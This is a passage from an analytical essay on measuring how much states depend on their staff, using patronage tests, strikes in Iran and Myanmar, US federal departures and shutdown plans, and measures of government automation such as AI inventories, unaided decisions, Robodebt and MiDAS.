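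Hiring that follows a threat within days, like the Saudi wave of 2011, is easier to interpret than hiring that follows a boom, because a ministry normally takes months to work out how many people a new school or police station needs.

None of these tests would detect steady political hiring. If a government gives every graduate a job each summer, its payroll grows smoothly, with no sudden jump to explain.

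### What expert ratings measure

Many countries have no payroll records that outsiders can use, so researchers ask experts. The research project Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) collects expert ratings for most of the world. For its question on "criteria for appointment decisions in the state administration", experts rate how far these decisions depend on personal and political connections rather than skills and merit. The scale runs from 0, if connections decide all appointments, to 4, if merit decides all of them, so a high score indicates little patronage.

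Typically five experts answer each of V-Dem's questions of judgement for a country, according to its *Varieties of Democracy Dataset*. Our World in Data's *Rigorous and impartial public administration* (2025) explains, for a related V-Dem question, that a statistical model converts the experts' answers into a continuous scale. The published scores therefore don't have to be whole numbers between 0 and 4, and a score of 2 doesn't mean that merit decides half of all appointments.

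The other main source is *The Quality of Government Expert Survey 2020* (Nistotskaya, Dahlberg and colleagues, 2021), run by the Quality of Government Institute at the University of Gothenburg. It gives countries one score for patronage in recruitment and another for merit. A higher patronage score means more political hiring, while a higher merit score means less, so it is easy to misread a table. The institute reports that it sent the survey to more than 6,000 experts in December 2019 and that 996 answered at least the first part.

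The patronage score covers 89 countries, but only for 2020. The list in the QoG Institute's *Patronage* includes the Netherlands and all five Nordic states, but Saudi Arabia is the only Gulf monarchy on it. Readers can therefore use the score to compare Saudi Arabia with these European countries, but not to study other Gulf monarchies, such as the United Arab Emirates, or to see whether any country has changed since 2020. V-Dem is more useful for following a country over time because it updates its data regularly, most recently in March 2026.

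Both projects publish a range around each score. The Gothenburg survey uses a 95 per cent credible interval: if the model is right, the true value has a 95 per cent chance of lying inside it. For example, if state A has a patronage score of 1.2 (interval 0.6 to 1.8) and state B has 0.9 (0.2 to 1.6), A ranks above B, but the intervals overlap so much that the true order could easily be the reverse. If state C has a score of −1.0 (−1.5 to −0.5), it very probably has less patronage than either.

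Experts can also differ in how strict they are. One might call a country corrupt for something another would hardly mention. The Gothenburg survey corrects for this by having experts also rate short descriptions of imaginary cases. If an expert rates these more harshly than others do, the model adjusts that expert's rating of the real country.

This procedure can't correct a mistake that all the experts share. Few of them have seen how a ministry chooses its clerks. They may rely on newspapers, other people's research or the country's general reputation, and an expert who knows that a country is rich and well run may assume that it hires fairly. If five experts all rely on that reputation, they will agree, and the interval will be narrow even if they are all wrong. V-Dem lets researchers download the individual experts' answers (*Download the data*, 2026), but agreement among those answers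 doesn't prove that the experts observed any hiring themselves.

Colonnelli and colleagues note that Brazil's civil service is, on paper, one of the most professional in Latin America, and that most of its public employees have passed an examination. An expert who judged by the law would probably give it a good score and miss much of what they found in the payroll records.

A single score can also combine kinds of political hiring that are diverging. *Norway*, a study of political appointments in that country, finds that the number of political appointees has gradually grown but that informal political influence over other appointments is largely absent. The main exception is the appointment of former ministers as county governors. An expert could reasonably report more political hiring than before if thinking of openly political posts, or almost none if thinking of the ordinary civil service.

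### Where there are no parties to compare

The Brazilian method works only where there are parties, contested elections and a public record of who supported whom. Most Gulf citizens have no party that could reward them. Favouritism there is more likely to be based on family, tribe, sect or region, so a researcher would have to look for it using surnames and birthplaces.

Changes of minister could partly replace elections as a test of political hiring. Suppose that members of one tribe make up 10 per cent of the qualified applicants to a ministry and get 11 per cent of its new posts. A member of the tribe becomes minister and the share rises to 24 per cent. Two years later somebody else takes over and it drops to 12. The rise would be hard to explain by merit, because the applicants were much the same throughout. The tribe's share of posts has to be compared with its share of qualified applicants,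 not its share of the whole population, because a tribe whose members live near the capital and have gone to better schools might get a large share of the posts without any favours.

Tests based on individuals can miss favouritism towards places. Marginal Revolution's *Ethnolinguistic favoritism in African politics* (2018) reproduces the abstract of a study by Andrew Dickens, who found that African leaders' patronage tends to go to ethnic regions rather than to individuals of a particular ethnic group. If a president builds a hospital in his home region and hires its staff fairly from everyone living nearby, a check of surnames within the region will miss the favouritism, which was in the choice of location. Dickens also found that ethnicity helps determine high-level appointments, so leading posts and the location of new jobs both need separate tests.

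Hiring by right of citizenship is the hardest case for these methods. Suppose 1,000 citizens with the required diploma apply for government work and all 1,000 get it. Every tribe, family and region has a success rate of 100 per cent, so a test for favouritism among citizens would correctly find none. That result would not rule out a political motive, because the government may have created all 1,000 posts to keep those citizens content. The preference for citizens shows up only when the comparison includes foreigners, and no statistical test is needed to detect it because the law openly reserves the jobs for citizens.

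Even if everyone can become a clerk, favouritism may still decide who gets the good jobs. Connections are then most useful when a clerk wants to become a director, so a study of promotions might find favouritism that a study of hiring would miss. Gulf House (2025), in an index of the six Gulf monarchies, includes a separate scale for access to leadership and sensitive positions, which is a more promising place to look than the entry grades.

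The choice of test therefore depends mostly on how a state distributes its jobs and what records it keeps:

| Kind of state | Most useful test | Main risk of error |
|---|---|---|
| Contested elections, with records of candidates or donors, as in Brazil | Compare supporters of narrow winners and narrow losers | Missing relatives and managers' friends |
| Contested elections, but no way to identify supporters | See whether jobs without an examination jump around changes of government | Mistaking a new policy for patronage |
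| No contested elections, with tribes or regions competing for posts | Compare each group's share of posts before and after a change of minister | Ignoring differences in qualifications |
| Jobs for nearly all citizens, as in Kuwait | Compare the number of new posts with protests and oil income, then look at promotions | Mistaking a growing population or better services for a political response |
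| No usable records | Use expert ratings with their intervals | Measuring reputation |

A test for the United Arab Emirates would compare the dates when the government announced new posts for citizens with its oil income and any signs of discontent.

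## What strikes and mass departures reveal

Estimates of which jobs are needed rely on disputable benchmarks. A strike or mass resignation provides more direct evidence, because people can see what stops when employees are not working. But such events are rare, and most happen during a political crisis that also disrupts services in other ways.

To interpret a strike or mass departure, a researcher needs to know who stopped working, what failed and how soon, who took over the work, and what the rulers conceded. Concessions are the hardest to interpret, because a ruler may raise strikers' pay out of fear of a riot rather than because anyone misses their work.

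### Iran, where the strikers could stop the rents

In the autumn of 1978, simultaneous strikes hit nearly every part of the public sector in Iran, the country Mahdavy was writing about when he described the rentier state. About a million civil servants and other government workers had struck, according to Time's *A grim week of strikes, slowdowns and lingering discontent*, and 400,000 schoolteachers were still out in early November. A strike by 37,000 oil workers had cut output from 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million, costing the government about $60 million a day.

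The oil strike cost the government about $60 million a day, or about $1,600 for each striking oil worker. The government's settlement with its other employees, who got pay rises of 25 to more than 100 per cent, cost $1.5 billion, or about $1,500 for each of the million strikers. On average, then, an oil worker's absence cost the government more in one day than its settlement with a civil servant. Yet the oil industry employed only 2.3 per cent of Iranian workers, or 4.5 per cent with subcontractors, as Jafari writes in *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil*.

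The civil servants got more of what they asked for than the oil workers did, but this doesn't show that the Shah needed them more. Many civil servants wanted money, which he could give, while by December the oil workers wanted him to give up power.

Some office workers proved hard to do without. Time reported that many of the employees who had won pay rises received no pay that week because finance ministry staff were still on strike. Other strikers were easier to replace, at least briefly. When a walkout by 11,000 Iran Air employees stranded some 20,000 pilgrims bound for Mecca, the Shah had the air force fly them there.

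Early in November the army occupied the oil installations, and most of the oil workers had returned by the 19th. A newspaper of 10 November in the archive Papers Past quoted industry sources who thought full production would take five or six weeks to resume even if the strike ended. It took about three. The strike then began again, and Jafari (2018), in *Oil, labour and revolution in Iran*, gives enough dated figures to follow it:

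| Date in 1978 | Barrels a day | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December | Just under 6 million | A new general strike was starting |
| 4 December | 3.8 million | The strike was spreading through the southern oilfields |
| Mid-December | Well under 1 million | Workers whom soldiers had forced to keep pumping had also stopped |
| 17 December | 2.2 million | The government had stepped up repression and threatened dismissals |
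| 30 December | 250,000 | Thousands had resigned and foreign staff had fled |

Force got oil workers back to work in November and again, briefly, in mid-December. After that it made things worse, and more than 6,000 of them resigned in December. The authorities found 500 replacements, mostly retired employees, who restarted one unit of the Tehran refinery and produced 17,000 barrels a day, less than 2 per cent of what Iranians used in winter. (A reserve of people who remember how to do the work matters even more once machines are doing that work.) Foreign staff had kept a little oil flowing, but they left after gunmen killed an American manager on 23 December.

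The Abadan refinery shows that minimum staffing depends on skills as well as numbers. A small group of operators ran the central process, and Jafari suggests that their sense of responsibility for the whole refinery was one reason they joined the strike last. While they stayed, the refinery kept producing at a reduced level, even though most of their colleagues had left. On 16 December some operators were back at work, but production stopped because their unit needed maintenance and the maintenance workers were on strike. The refinery could apparently run without maintenance staff for some days, but not for weeks.

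By late December the army and the ministries were short of fuel. Officials met on the 26th and concluded that they couldn't even organise rationing. The same day the Shah told an adviser, "We are melting away". The monarchy fell less than seven weeks later.

Huge demonstrations were also weakening the government, so the oil strike was not solely responsible. But there had been demonstrations since January, and as late as 28 September the US Defense Intelligence Agency expected the Shah to stay in power for another ten years. This timing fits Jafari's argument that the oil strikes were crucial, both because they deprived the state of revenue and fuel and because everyone who queued for petrol could see that the government was in trouble.

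The oil workers were striking against the Shah in particular, and Iran's next rulers needed them as much as he had. On 29 December a committee set up on Ayatollah Khomeini's instructions began persuading them to produce fuel for Iranian households, and by late January it was issuing export permits.

### Myanmar, where the junta kept its gas and its soldiers

Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021. The next day, doctors at Mandalay's general hospital announced that they would not work for the new regime, and the strike that followed became known as the civil disobedience movement. At its peak, nearly half of the country's one million civil servants took part, according to the Independent Research Network's *Myanmar's Civil Disobedience Movement* (2022). The National Unity Government's *Myanmar's Civil Disobedience Movement* (2021) counted 417,060 strikers in September 2021, but this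 rival government, formed by opponents of the coup, had an incentive to report a high number.

By 8 February almost all branches of private banks had closed. Railway workers were among the first to strike, and the trains stopped. The Los Angeles Times' *Idle businesses, uncollected taxes. How Myanmar is tumbling toward a 'failed state'* (2021) reported that taxes were going uncollected and that trade had stalled because customs agents and lorry drivers were on strike. About 90 per cent of health workers reportedly joined the strikes in the first month, according to New Mandala. Crisis Group's *The Cost of the Coup* (2021) reported that COVID-19 testing had stopped, and warned that the state was close to collapse.

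But the junta survived, even though it had lost far more employees than the Shah's oil industry had. Most of the strikers did work that the junta could go without for a long time. By the rival government's count, about 300,000 of the 417,060 strikers worked in education. A later figure from the teachers' federation, more than 200,000, would still be about half. The Associated Press's *100 days in power, Myanmar junta holds pretense of control* (2021) described state schooling as beginning to collapse, but that did not deprive the generals of income or weapons.

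Myanmar's military kept receiving income from gas after the coup. *Myanmar Protesters Answer Military's Bullets With an Economic Shutdown*, a news report from the time, describes a technician who left his job on an offshore platform in the Shwe gas field. Most of his colleagues were foreigners, and he expected other Myanmar workers to replace him. Production at the field had not fallen since the coup.

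Most soldiers stayed too. By the start of April, about 800 police officers had resigned, joined the movement or left the country, but Crisis Group knew of very few army deserters. The rival government later claimed that more than 2,000 soldiers had deserted, still a tiny number compared with the civilian workers on strike. Refusals of the kind Kulveit and colleagues describe were too rare to stop the junta from using force against everyone else.

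The junta could also outlast the strikers, who had lost their salaries. Hospitals sent letters telling staff to return, and one railway worker had to leave his government flat, DW reported. Frontier Myanmar's *Striking civil servants still face regime's wrath, 18 months on* describes blacklists that kept strikers from taking other jobs or travelling. The authorities dismissed more than 130,000 teachers, over a third of the total. By late 2022 an estimated 150,000 or more strikers had returned to work, though the rival government still had about 350,000 on its register. Together these figures imply that the strike involved about half a million people at its peak, unless some who returned were still on the register.

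The strikers' work mattered to the junta. Without it, the junta lost revenue and much of its ability to govern, and it probably had to rely more on violence. Still, the case shows that a ruler who keeps the soldiers and a source of rent can survive the loss of most other state functions, at least for a year or two.

### When the public needs work that rulers can do without

Myanmar's electricity staff went on strike in a way that deprived the junta of revenue but kept households supplied with power. The rival government reported that 50,000 of them had joined the movement and were ignoring orders to collect payment, but were unofficially keeping the grid running. Many of the doctors who left state hospitals also went on treating patients in charity clinics and at home.

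A strike's effects on rulers and on the public need separate records. Measuring only power cuts would have suggested that the electricity strike had no effect, and counting empty desks in hospitals would have overstated how many patients went untreated. If nobody collects electricity bills, the state suffers within weeks while its customers are better off for a time, whereas a halt in teaching harms children within weeks but may not harm a military government for years. Soldiers in Myanmar even set up bases in schools, universities and hospitals, which Crisis Group thought was partly to stop the opposition from organising there.

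Strikes therefore show which workers rulers need, but they are a poor guide to which jobs a government should keep. The junta may value one gas technician as much as a hundred teachers, and a reformer who judged jobs the same way would close the schools.

The gap is usually smaller in a democracy, because parents vote. If a teachers' strike closes every school in a country with fair elections, ministers have a reason to settle it even if they have no use for educated workers. This political dependence would disappear if the elections did, so a quick settlement with teachers in a democracy doesn't show that a government without elections would need them just as much.

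### The American departures of 2025

The US government was trying to cut staff in 2025, so that year's departures are very different evidence from a strike. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted about 378,000 people leaving 22 large federal agencies during the year and about 127,000 joining (*Federal Agency Workforce Changes*, 2026). Staff numbers fell by 11.3 per cent, to just over 2 million. The government's personnel office put departures at about 317,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Workforce's Toll After a Year of DOGE and Trump* (2025). GAO's count includes temporary staff and transfers between agencies, which may explain part of the difference.

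The education department shrank by 45.6 per cent, while the Department of Homeland Security shrank by only 0.9 per cent because it hired almost as many people as the nearly 28,000 who left. The hiring freeze exempted jobs in immigration enforcement, national security and public safety, so the pattern of cuts is good evidence of which work the administration wanted to keep, but much weaker evidence of what would have failed, since an administration can leave a job empty because it dislikes the work.

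Staffing figures alone can't show what failed, so researchers also need figures on services. The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions, lost 13.7 per cent of its staff and hired just 91 people. Many of the lost jobs were probably surplus if it went on settling claims as fast and as accurately as before, but many were needed if waits and errors grew. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration's Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency* argues that nobody could assess the effects on agencies' work during 2025 because the government did not reveal where it was cutting. Such evidence would also be useful elsewhere, for instance in the Netherlands, which plans to cut 25,000 civil servants. *Can AI Replace Government Jobs* (Reid, 2026) compares the Dutch plan with the American departures.

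Researchers who do get service figures will have to be careful about dates. About 129,000 people left under a scheme that let them stop work and stay on full pay until as late as the end of September. Suppose a fifth of an office's staff went home in April under this scheme, and its average reply time rose from 10 days to 18 by June. Its payroll would not have changed until October. Anyone who compared reply times with the payroll would conclude that the delays began before the staff left, and might blame something else.

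Rehiring does not necessarily show that an agency needed the worker. In 2025 two federal courts ordered about 20 agencies to reinstate employees they had dismissed during their probationary periods, though higher courts later suspended the orders. GAO could not tell how many of the 127,000 people hired were returning employees. A list of the people agencies chose to invite back, showing how long each job had been empty, would be better evidence. It should also include contractors, whom GAO's figures leave out.

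### Lists of who must work in a shutdown

Government shutdowns also provide a readily available measure of which employees the United States needs at once. When Congress fails to approve spending, many agencies have no money for salaries. The law then bars them from using unpaid staff except in emergencies that threaten human life or property (Holland & Knight, *Government Shutdown Advisory*, 2025). Agency heads decide with their lawyers which activities may continue (Congressional Research Service, *Government Shutdowns and Executive Branch Operations*, 2026), and must keep a shutdown plan ready.

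The Partnership for Public Service's *How the Federal Workforce is Impacted During a Government Shutdown (2025 Update)* (2025) divides employees into those who must work without pay, those whom agencies send home, and those who work as usual because their pay comes from another source. Bloomberg Government's *What a Government Shutdown Means* (2025) reported that when a shutdown began in October 2025, the Congressional Budget Office expected agencies to send home about 750,000 people, or about a third of the civilian federal workforce. The government didn't necessarily need the other two thirds urgently, since they included people who kept working because their pay came from another source.

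The treasury department's 2023 shutdown plan would have sent home more than 60 per cent of its staff, and its 2025 plan only about 2 per cent. The share fell because a 2022 law had given the tax service separate money, which let its employees keep working with pay, and not because the department had decided that nearly everyone was essential.

Suppose an agency has 1,000 employees. Fees pay for 300 of them, and the money for the other 700 runs out. The agency's lawyers judge 250 of those 700, or 36 per cent, necessary. These 250 must work without pay, and the remaining 450 go home. The plan doesn't show whether the 300 paid from fees are necessary. Some of them may do nothing urgent, so counting all 550 who keep working could overstate how many people the agency needs at once.

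These plans also leave out work whose absence takes months to show. A bridge inspector can stay home for two weeks without anyone noticing, but over three years without inspection a crack may grow until the bridge has to close. Because the legal test concerns emergencies, a plan will tend to include the engineer who closes a dangerous bridge but not the inspector who could have prevented the danger. Many auditors, researchers and people who train new staff are left out for the same reason. A shutdown plan is therefore best treated as an estimate of minimum staffing for the first few days. If an agency recalls some of its absent staff in the fourth week, that is roughly when their absence began to matter.

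### From an absence to an estimate

Anyone estimating minimum staffing from a strike has to decide how much service counts as keeping the function running. Suppose a passport office with 200 employees normally issues 1,000 passports a day, and the government could tolerate 400 a day for a while. In the first week of a strike, 90 people come in and issue 700 a day. In the second week, 60 come in and issue 450. In the third, 45 come in but issue none, because the last printer technician has joined the strike.

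So 60 people were enough, as long as one of them could run the printer. The third week doesn't show that 45 would be too few, because a single technician might have restarted production. But suppose the 60 were working 12 hours a day instead of 8, with 10 soldiers working alongside them. Those 70 people would work as many hours as 105 people on normal days. A fair estimate would then be that the office needs about 70 people to run for a few weeks and about 105 to run for a year. Researchers should report both numbers, along with how long training another printer technician would take.

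People who strike or quit are not a random sample of employees, and this can bias the estimate in either direction. At Abadan the people the refinery needed most were the last to leave, so a researcher who saw only the first week would have thought it could run without most of its staff. In Myanmar few senior officials joined the strike, so it provides little evidence of how ministries would have managed without them. Most of the American government employees who left in 2025 resigned or retired, and people who can easily find another job or are close to a pension may do different work from those who stay. Strike organisers can also call out the few employees whose absence will do the most damage. If a strike by 2 per cent of a ministry's staff halts all its payments, that does not show that any other 2 per cent could do the same.

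Even a good estimate from a short strike will usually be too low for a long absence. The passport office might keep issuing 450 passports a day by skipping checks on old records, and nobody would know until forged passports turned up at a border the following year. Researchers should check for errors, backlogs and neglected maintenance after six months and again after a year, and raise the estimate if they find any.

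## Measuring how much administration AI carries out

If the staff of a heavily automated office went on strike, very little might stop, at least in the first week. This could be because the government no longer needs them, or because the software has not broken down yet. Strikes are also too rare to rely on, so researchers need other ways to measure how much of the work machines do.

Five measures are worth having. From the weakest evidence of falling dependence to the strongest, they are:

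1. AI exposure, an estimate of how much of the work AI could do.
2. Adoption, a count of the AI systems that agencies have.
3. The share of unaided decisions, meaning cases that a machine decides and carries out with no official approving them first.
4. Minimum staffing after automation, counted with the machines switched on.
5. The state of the manual fallback, meaning the staff, records and skills with which people could do the work if the machines were off.

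Governments and think tanks publish a lot about exposure and adoption, and very little about the rest.

### Estimates of what AI could do

Straub, Hashem and colleagues (2024) at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, made an early attempt to estimate how much of a central government's work AI could do. *AI for bureaucratic productivity* lists 377 online services and estimates that they handle about 965 million transactions a year, of which more than 600 million are checks on whether a vehicle is taxed. The paper concentrates on 201 services that require a decision, such as issuing a passport, which handle about 143 million transactions a year.

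They read each service's web page and worked out which tasks from an international list of 193 officials would have to do. They labelled each task as routine or not, and called a service highly automatable if at least 75 per cent of its tasks were routine. By this test, 84 per cent of the 143 million transactions were highly automatable.

The score gives every task the same weight, however long it takes. A service with three routine two-minute tasks and one 30-minute interview would score 0.75 and count as highly automatable, though the interview takes up five sixths of the time. Straub and colleagues also didn't measure how much of the work was already automated. A service could score 1 because a computer has handled it for twenty years, in which case the government already doesn't need clerks for it.

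Saving one minute on each highly automatable transaction would free an estimated 1,200 years of work annually. The British government has about 500,000 civil servants, so this is only about a quarter of one per cent of their time.

The Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024) was much more ambitious, estimating that AI could partly automate more than 40 per cent of public employees' tasks and save a fifth of their time. After leaving out professions with severe staff shortages, it put the potential saving at £41 billion a year. These numbers came largely from GPT-4's output, according to 404 Media's *AI Finds That AI Is Great In New Garbage Research*. They may still be right, but a language model's rating of a job description is much weaker evidence than watching somebody do the job. A later Turing Institute study, reported in Computer Weekly,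 similarly estimated that AI could support up to 41 per cent of public-sector tasks.

Measured results have been much smaller so far. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits, let 3,549 staff use Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot between October 2024 and March 2025. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports that they saved an average of 19 minutes a day. That is about 4 per cent of a working day rather than a fifth. The trial focused on central office staff, whose work probably suits Copilot better than front-line work does.

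Thomas and Woolgar's *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (2025) describes the British trade department's three-month trial of M365 Copilot with 1,000 licences. Most users saved some time, but the evaluators found no evidence that this made the department more productive, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025). Bowie's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* (2026) reports that only about 26 per cent of British civil servants in the latest survey said AI saved them more than an hour a week.

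The financial savings are also small. HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026) attributes £366 million of the year's £9.2 billion in efficiencies, or 4 per cent, to technology and digital transformation. Dunton's *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs* (2024) reports that the Blair Institute expected savings of £10 billion a year by the end of the current parliament. The comparison is rough because the parliament has years to run, the Treasury's category includes retiring old computers, and departments may have recorded some savings from AI under other headings, such as workforce. The departments supplied the Treasury's figures, which nobody has audited.

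The Copilot trials tested tools from 2024 and early 2025. AI has become far more capable since, so the trials are a poor guide to what it could do in a ministry today. But more recent estimates of what staff gain aren't dramatically higher. In October 2026, a US State Department official said the department's chatbot saved people about two hours a week (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

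A large time saving wouldn't necessarily reduce the state's dependence on its officials either. AI might let an official write decisions twice as fast, but if the law still requires her to approve each one, the state can't issue any when she stops working.

### What agencies say they use

Inventories count AI systems that exist or are in development. A mix of laws and executive orders requires American federal agencies to report how they use AI, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The White House budget office published the newest inventory on 14 April 2026. It lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, and 1,818 of those uses were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

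Even the growth rate is uncertain. The official comparison shows an increase of 105 per cent, from 1,757 uses in 2024 to 3,611. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69 per cent, probably because it started from a fuller count for 2024. PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* puts that year's total at 2,133, which would make the increase 69 per cent.

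Some of the growth is surely real. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 to 282 in one year. But a chatbot that helps six press officers and a system that settles a million claims each count as one use. An agency could therefore double its total without automating much, or add just one use that automates nearly everything it does.

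Brookings found that nearly 60 per cent of the uses whose stage was known were at the pilot stage or earlier. The inventory leaves out AI deployed by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. Agencies describe their own systems, and some offices don't know what to report. GAO once recommended that 15 agencies correct or complete their inventories.

The inventory's "high-impact" label comes closer to measuring dependence. Agencies must apply it to a use if the output is the principal basis for certain important decisions or actions, and they applied it to 445 uses, or 12.3 per cent. But each agency judges for itself what counts as the principal basis. Brookings matched entries across the two years and found 32 uses that had lost their earlier label for systems affecting people's rights or safety. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason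 was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that a watchdog told the Small Business Administration in September 2026 to classify its high-impact uses better. The label also doesn't show whether an official approves each case.

Britain and the Netherlands publish registers of individual tools. The British register covers tools that significantly influence decisions or deal directly with the public, according to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records in May 2025, and *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports 125 by April 2026. The government met its target of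 publishing every relevant tool by the end of 2025, but the target covered only tools it had identified by March 2025 and excluded the public bodies attached to departments.

The Dutch register is eleven times as large as the British one, but it also includes municipalities, so the difference in size doesn't show how much more automated Dutch government is. According to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026), it grew from 1,034 descriptions in July 2025 to 1,421 in April 2026. This growth may include systems that had been running for a long time before officials described them. At the end of 2024, the transparency group Open State estimated in *Algoritmetransparantie 5 sterrenmodel samenvatting* (2024) that the register held only 2 per cent of the government algorithms with a significant impact on people, so officials could add hundreds of descriptions a year without any new automation.

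The OECD has called the British standard world-leading, and Estonia has translated and tested it. If more countries adopted the same format, their counts might eventually be comparable.

These lists are least complete for policing. The US Justice Department listed 315 entries but said that it had withheld some information, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. In the Netherlands, organisations may in exceptional cases keep details of an algorithm off the register to protect criminal investigations, and record the algorithm internally instead, according to a ministerial letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but it means that outsiders know least about automation in policing, which is the work rulers most need done.

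### Cases that no official approves

An agency could calculate its share of unaided decisions from its computer logs, which record each case's outcome and, if an official approved it, that person's login and the time. If the agency decided 100,000 cases last year and no official approved 60,000 of them, the unaided share is 0.6. Governments rarely publish this figure. Outsiders learn about it mostly from court cases and inquiries, so they know most about systems that went wrong.

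The figure can be too low if officials approve cases without properly checking them. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that busy officials will tend to accept a polished draft because checking the records behind it takes much more effort. An official who approves 400 cases in an eight-hour day spends an average of 72 seconds on each. Niu gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an algorithm to flag possible fraud. Case officers could in theory review each file, but they rarely overcame the presumption of guilt that came with a high-risk label.

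An agency could test its officials' approvals by adding 50 cases with deliberate mistakes to the queue. If officials catch 45, their approvals are meaningful checks, but if they catch only three, the agency should publish the unaided share twice, once as logged and once counting the approved cases as unaided.

The unaided share can also rise because staff leave. Will reports that Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security at the US Department of Agriculture, said in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources. Rojas was talking about AI tools in general rather than decisions on farm payments, and he wanted the tools to have minimal privileges and constant monitoring. An adviser at the customs and border agency, speaking at the same event, wanted to keep humans in the loop. But the pressure Rojas described could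 affect any department whose staff shrinks faster than its workload.

Suppose staff cuts halve the number of cases that officials can handle in the example above, from 40,000 to 20,000. If the agency lets the machine decide the other 20,000, the unaided share rises from 0.6 to 0.8. If it leaves them undecided, the share still rises to 0.75, because the machine's 60,000 cases are now out of 80,000 decided, even though the agency has automated nothing new and 20,000 people are waiting. Researchers therefore need the number of unaided cases and the size of the backlog as well as the share.

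### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Its computers compared the annual income employers had reported to the tax office with the fortnightly income recipients had reported to the welfare agency. Before the scheme, officials investigated differences themselves and could ask employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, the system sent a letter asking the recipient to explain the difference. If the recipient didn't reply or couldn't find old payslips, the system spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

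This averaging was wrong for anyone whose income varied. A woman might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and live on benefits for the other half. Her annual income would be $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The system would record her as having earned $1,000 in every fortnight for which she had correctly reported nothing, and issue a demand for some of her benefits back.

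Officials had made about 20,000 such checks a year, while at its height the scheme began up to 20,000 a week. Early in 2017 the government acknowledged that about one in five people who received a first letter turned out to owe nothing. Nobody has calculated a full error rate for the debts themselves, but in 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The method was unlawful because an average can't prove what somebody earned in a particular fortnight.

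People noticed the problem long before the scheme stopped. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging was probably unlawful. Colleen Taylor, who worked on the debts, told her superiors in 2017 that the scheme was treating people unfairly. From March of that year, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals began ruling against averaging. The government did not appeal, and the rulings remained unpublished. The scheme kept raising debts from averages alone until November 2019, when the government conceded a case that Deanna Amato had brought in the Federal Court. Refunds followed in 2020, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

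### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. MiDAS looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported, and sent claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If they didn't answer within about ten days, or gave an answer that the system treated as an admission, it could find them guilty of fraud with no official involved. They then had to repay the money in question plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, which the state could take from their wages and tax refunds.

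The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015:

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

An earlier review of 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone put the error rate at 93 per cent. The two groups in the table probably contained different kinds of cases, so the gap between 85 and 44 per cent doesn't measure how much the officials reduced errors. But human involvement can't be much of a safeguard if 44 per cent of the resulting fraud findings are wrong.

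Claimants sued in federal court in 2015, and later that year the agency stopped relying on the computer alone to determine fraud. A 2017 settlement required it to review old cases, and it reversed tens of thousands of them. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

Neither scheme needed what people would now call advanced AI. Robodebt relied on division, and MiDAS applied fixed rules. An inventory of AI systems might have omitted both, although they decided more cases without human help than many of the systems such inventories list.

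### Why public failures can become rarer as automation grows

Counting the failures that reach the news is an unreliable way to track errors, because the count can fall while errors rise. Suppose a government's systems make 10,000 serious errors in a year and one in 1,000 becomes public, for a total of ten. Five years later the systems make 20,000 errors, but the government has become better at settling complaints quietly, so only one in 5,000 becomes public, for a total of four.

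Niu argues that this may happen in capable states. A government with good online services can receive complaints, correct some errors and delay dealing with others before they turn into a public dispute. Its record would then look equally clean whether it had eliminated its errors or hidden them.

Niu compared ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, using a public database of AI failures and a UN index of online government services that runs from 0 to 1. When a country's index rose by 0.1, the probability that the database recorded any failure there in the following year was about 10 percentage points lower. Among countries with recorded failures, however, the index was not clearly related to the number of failures.

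This evidence is thin. The main result comes from 80 yearly observations and misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. A different method gives a significant result, but that result depends on only six of the countries. The UN publishes its index every two years, so the 80 observations contain fewer than 80 separate measurements of it. The database also includes failures by private companies, such as accidents with self-driving cars, which governments have much less power to hide. Niu concedes that capable states may have fewer recorded failures because they really are safer.

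Robodebt partly supports the argument. The government repeatedly lost at the tribunal in unpublished rulings, which is very much what Niu has in mind. But newspapers, the ombudsman and a Senate committee all examined the scheme in 2017, and it continued for another two years. The public knew about many of the errors but had no quick way of making ministers act. Researchers would do better to take a random sample of unaided decisions each year, including those that nobody has complained about, and have independent officials decide them again by hand.

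### How many people an automated office still needs

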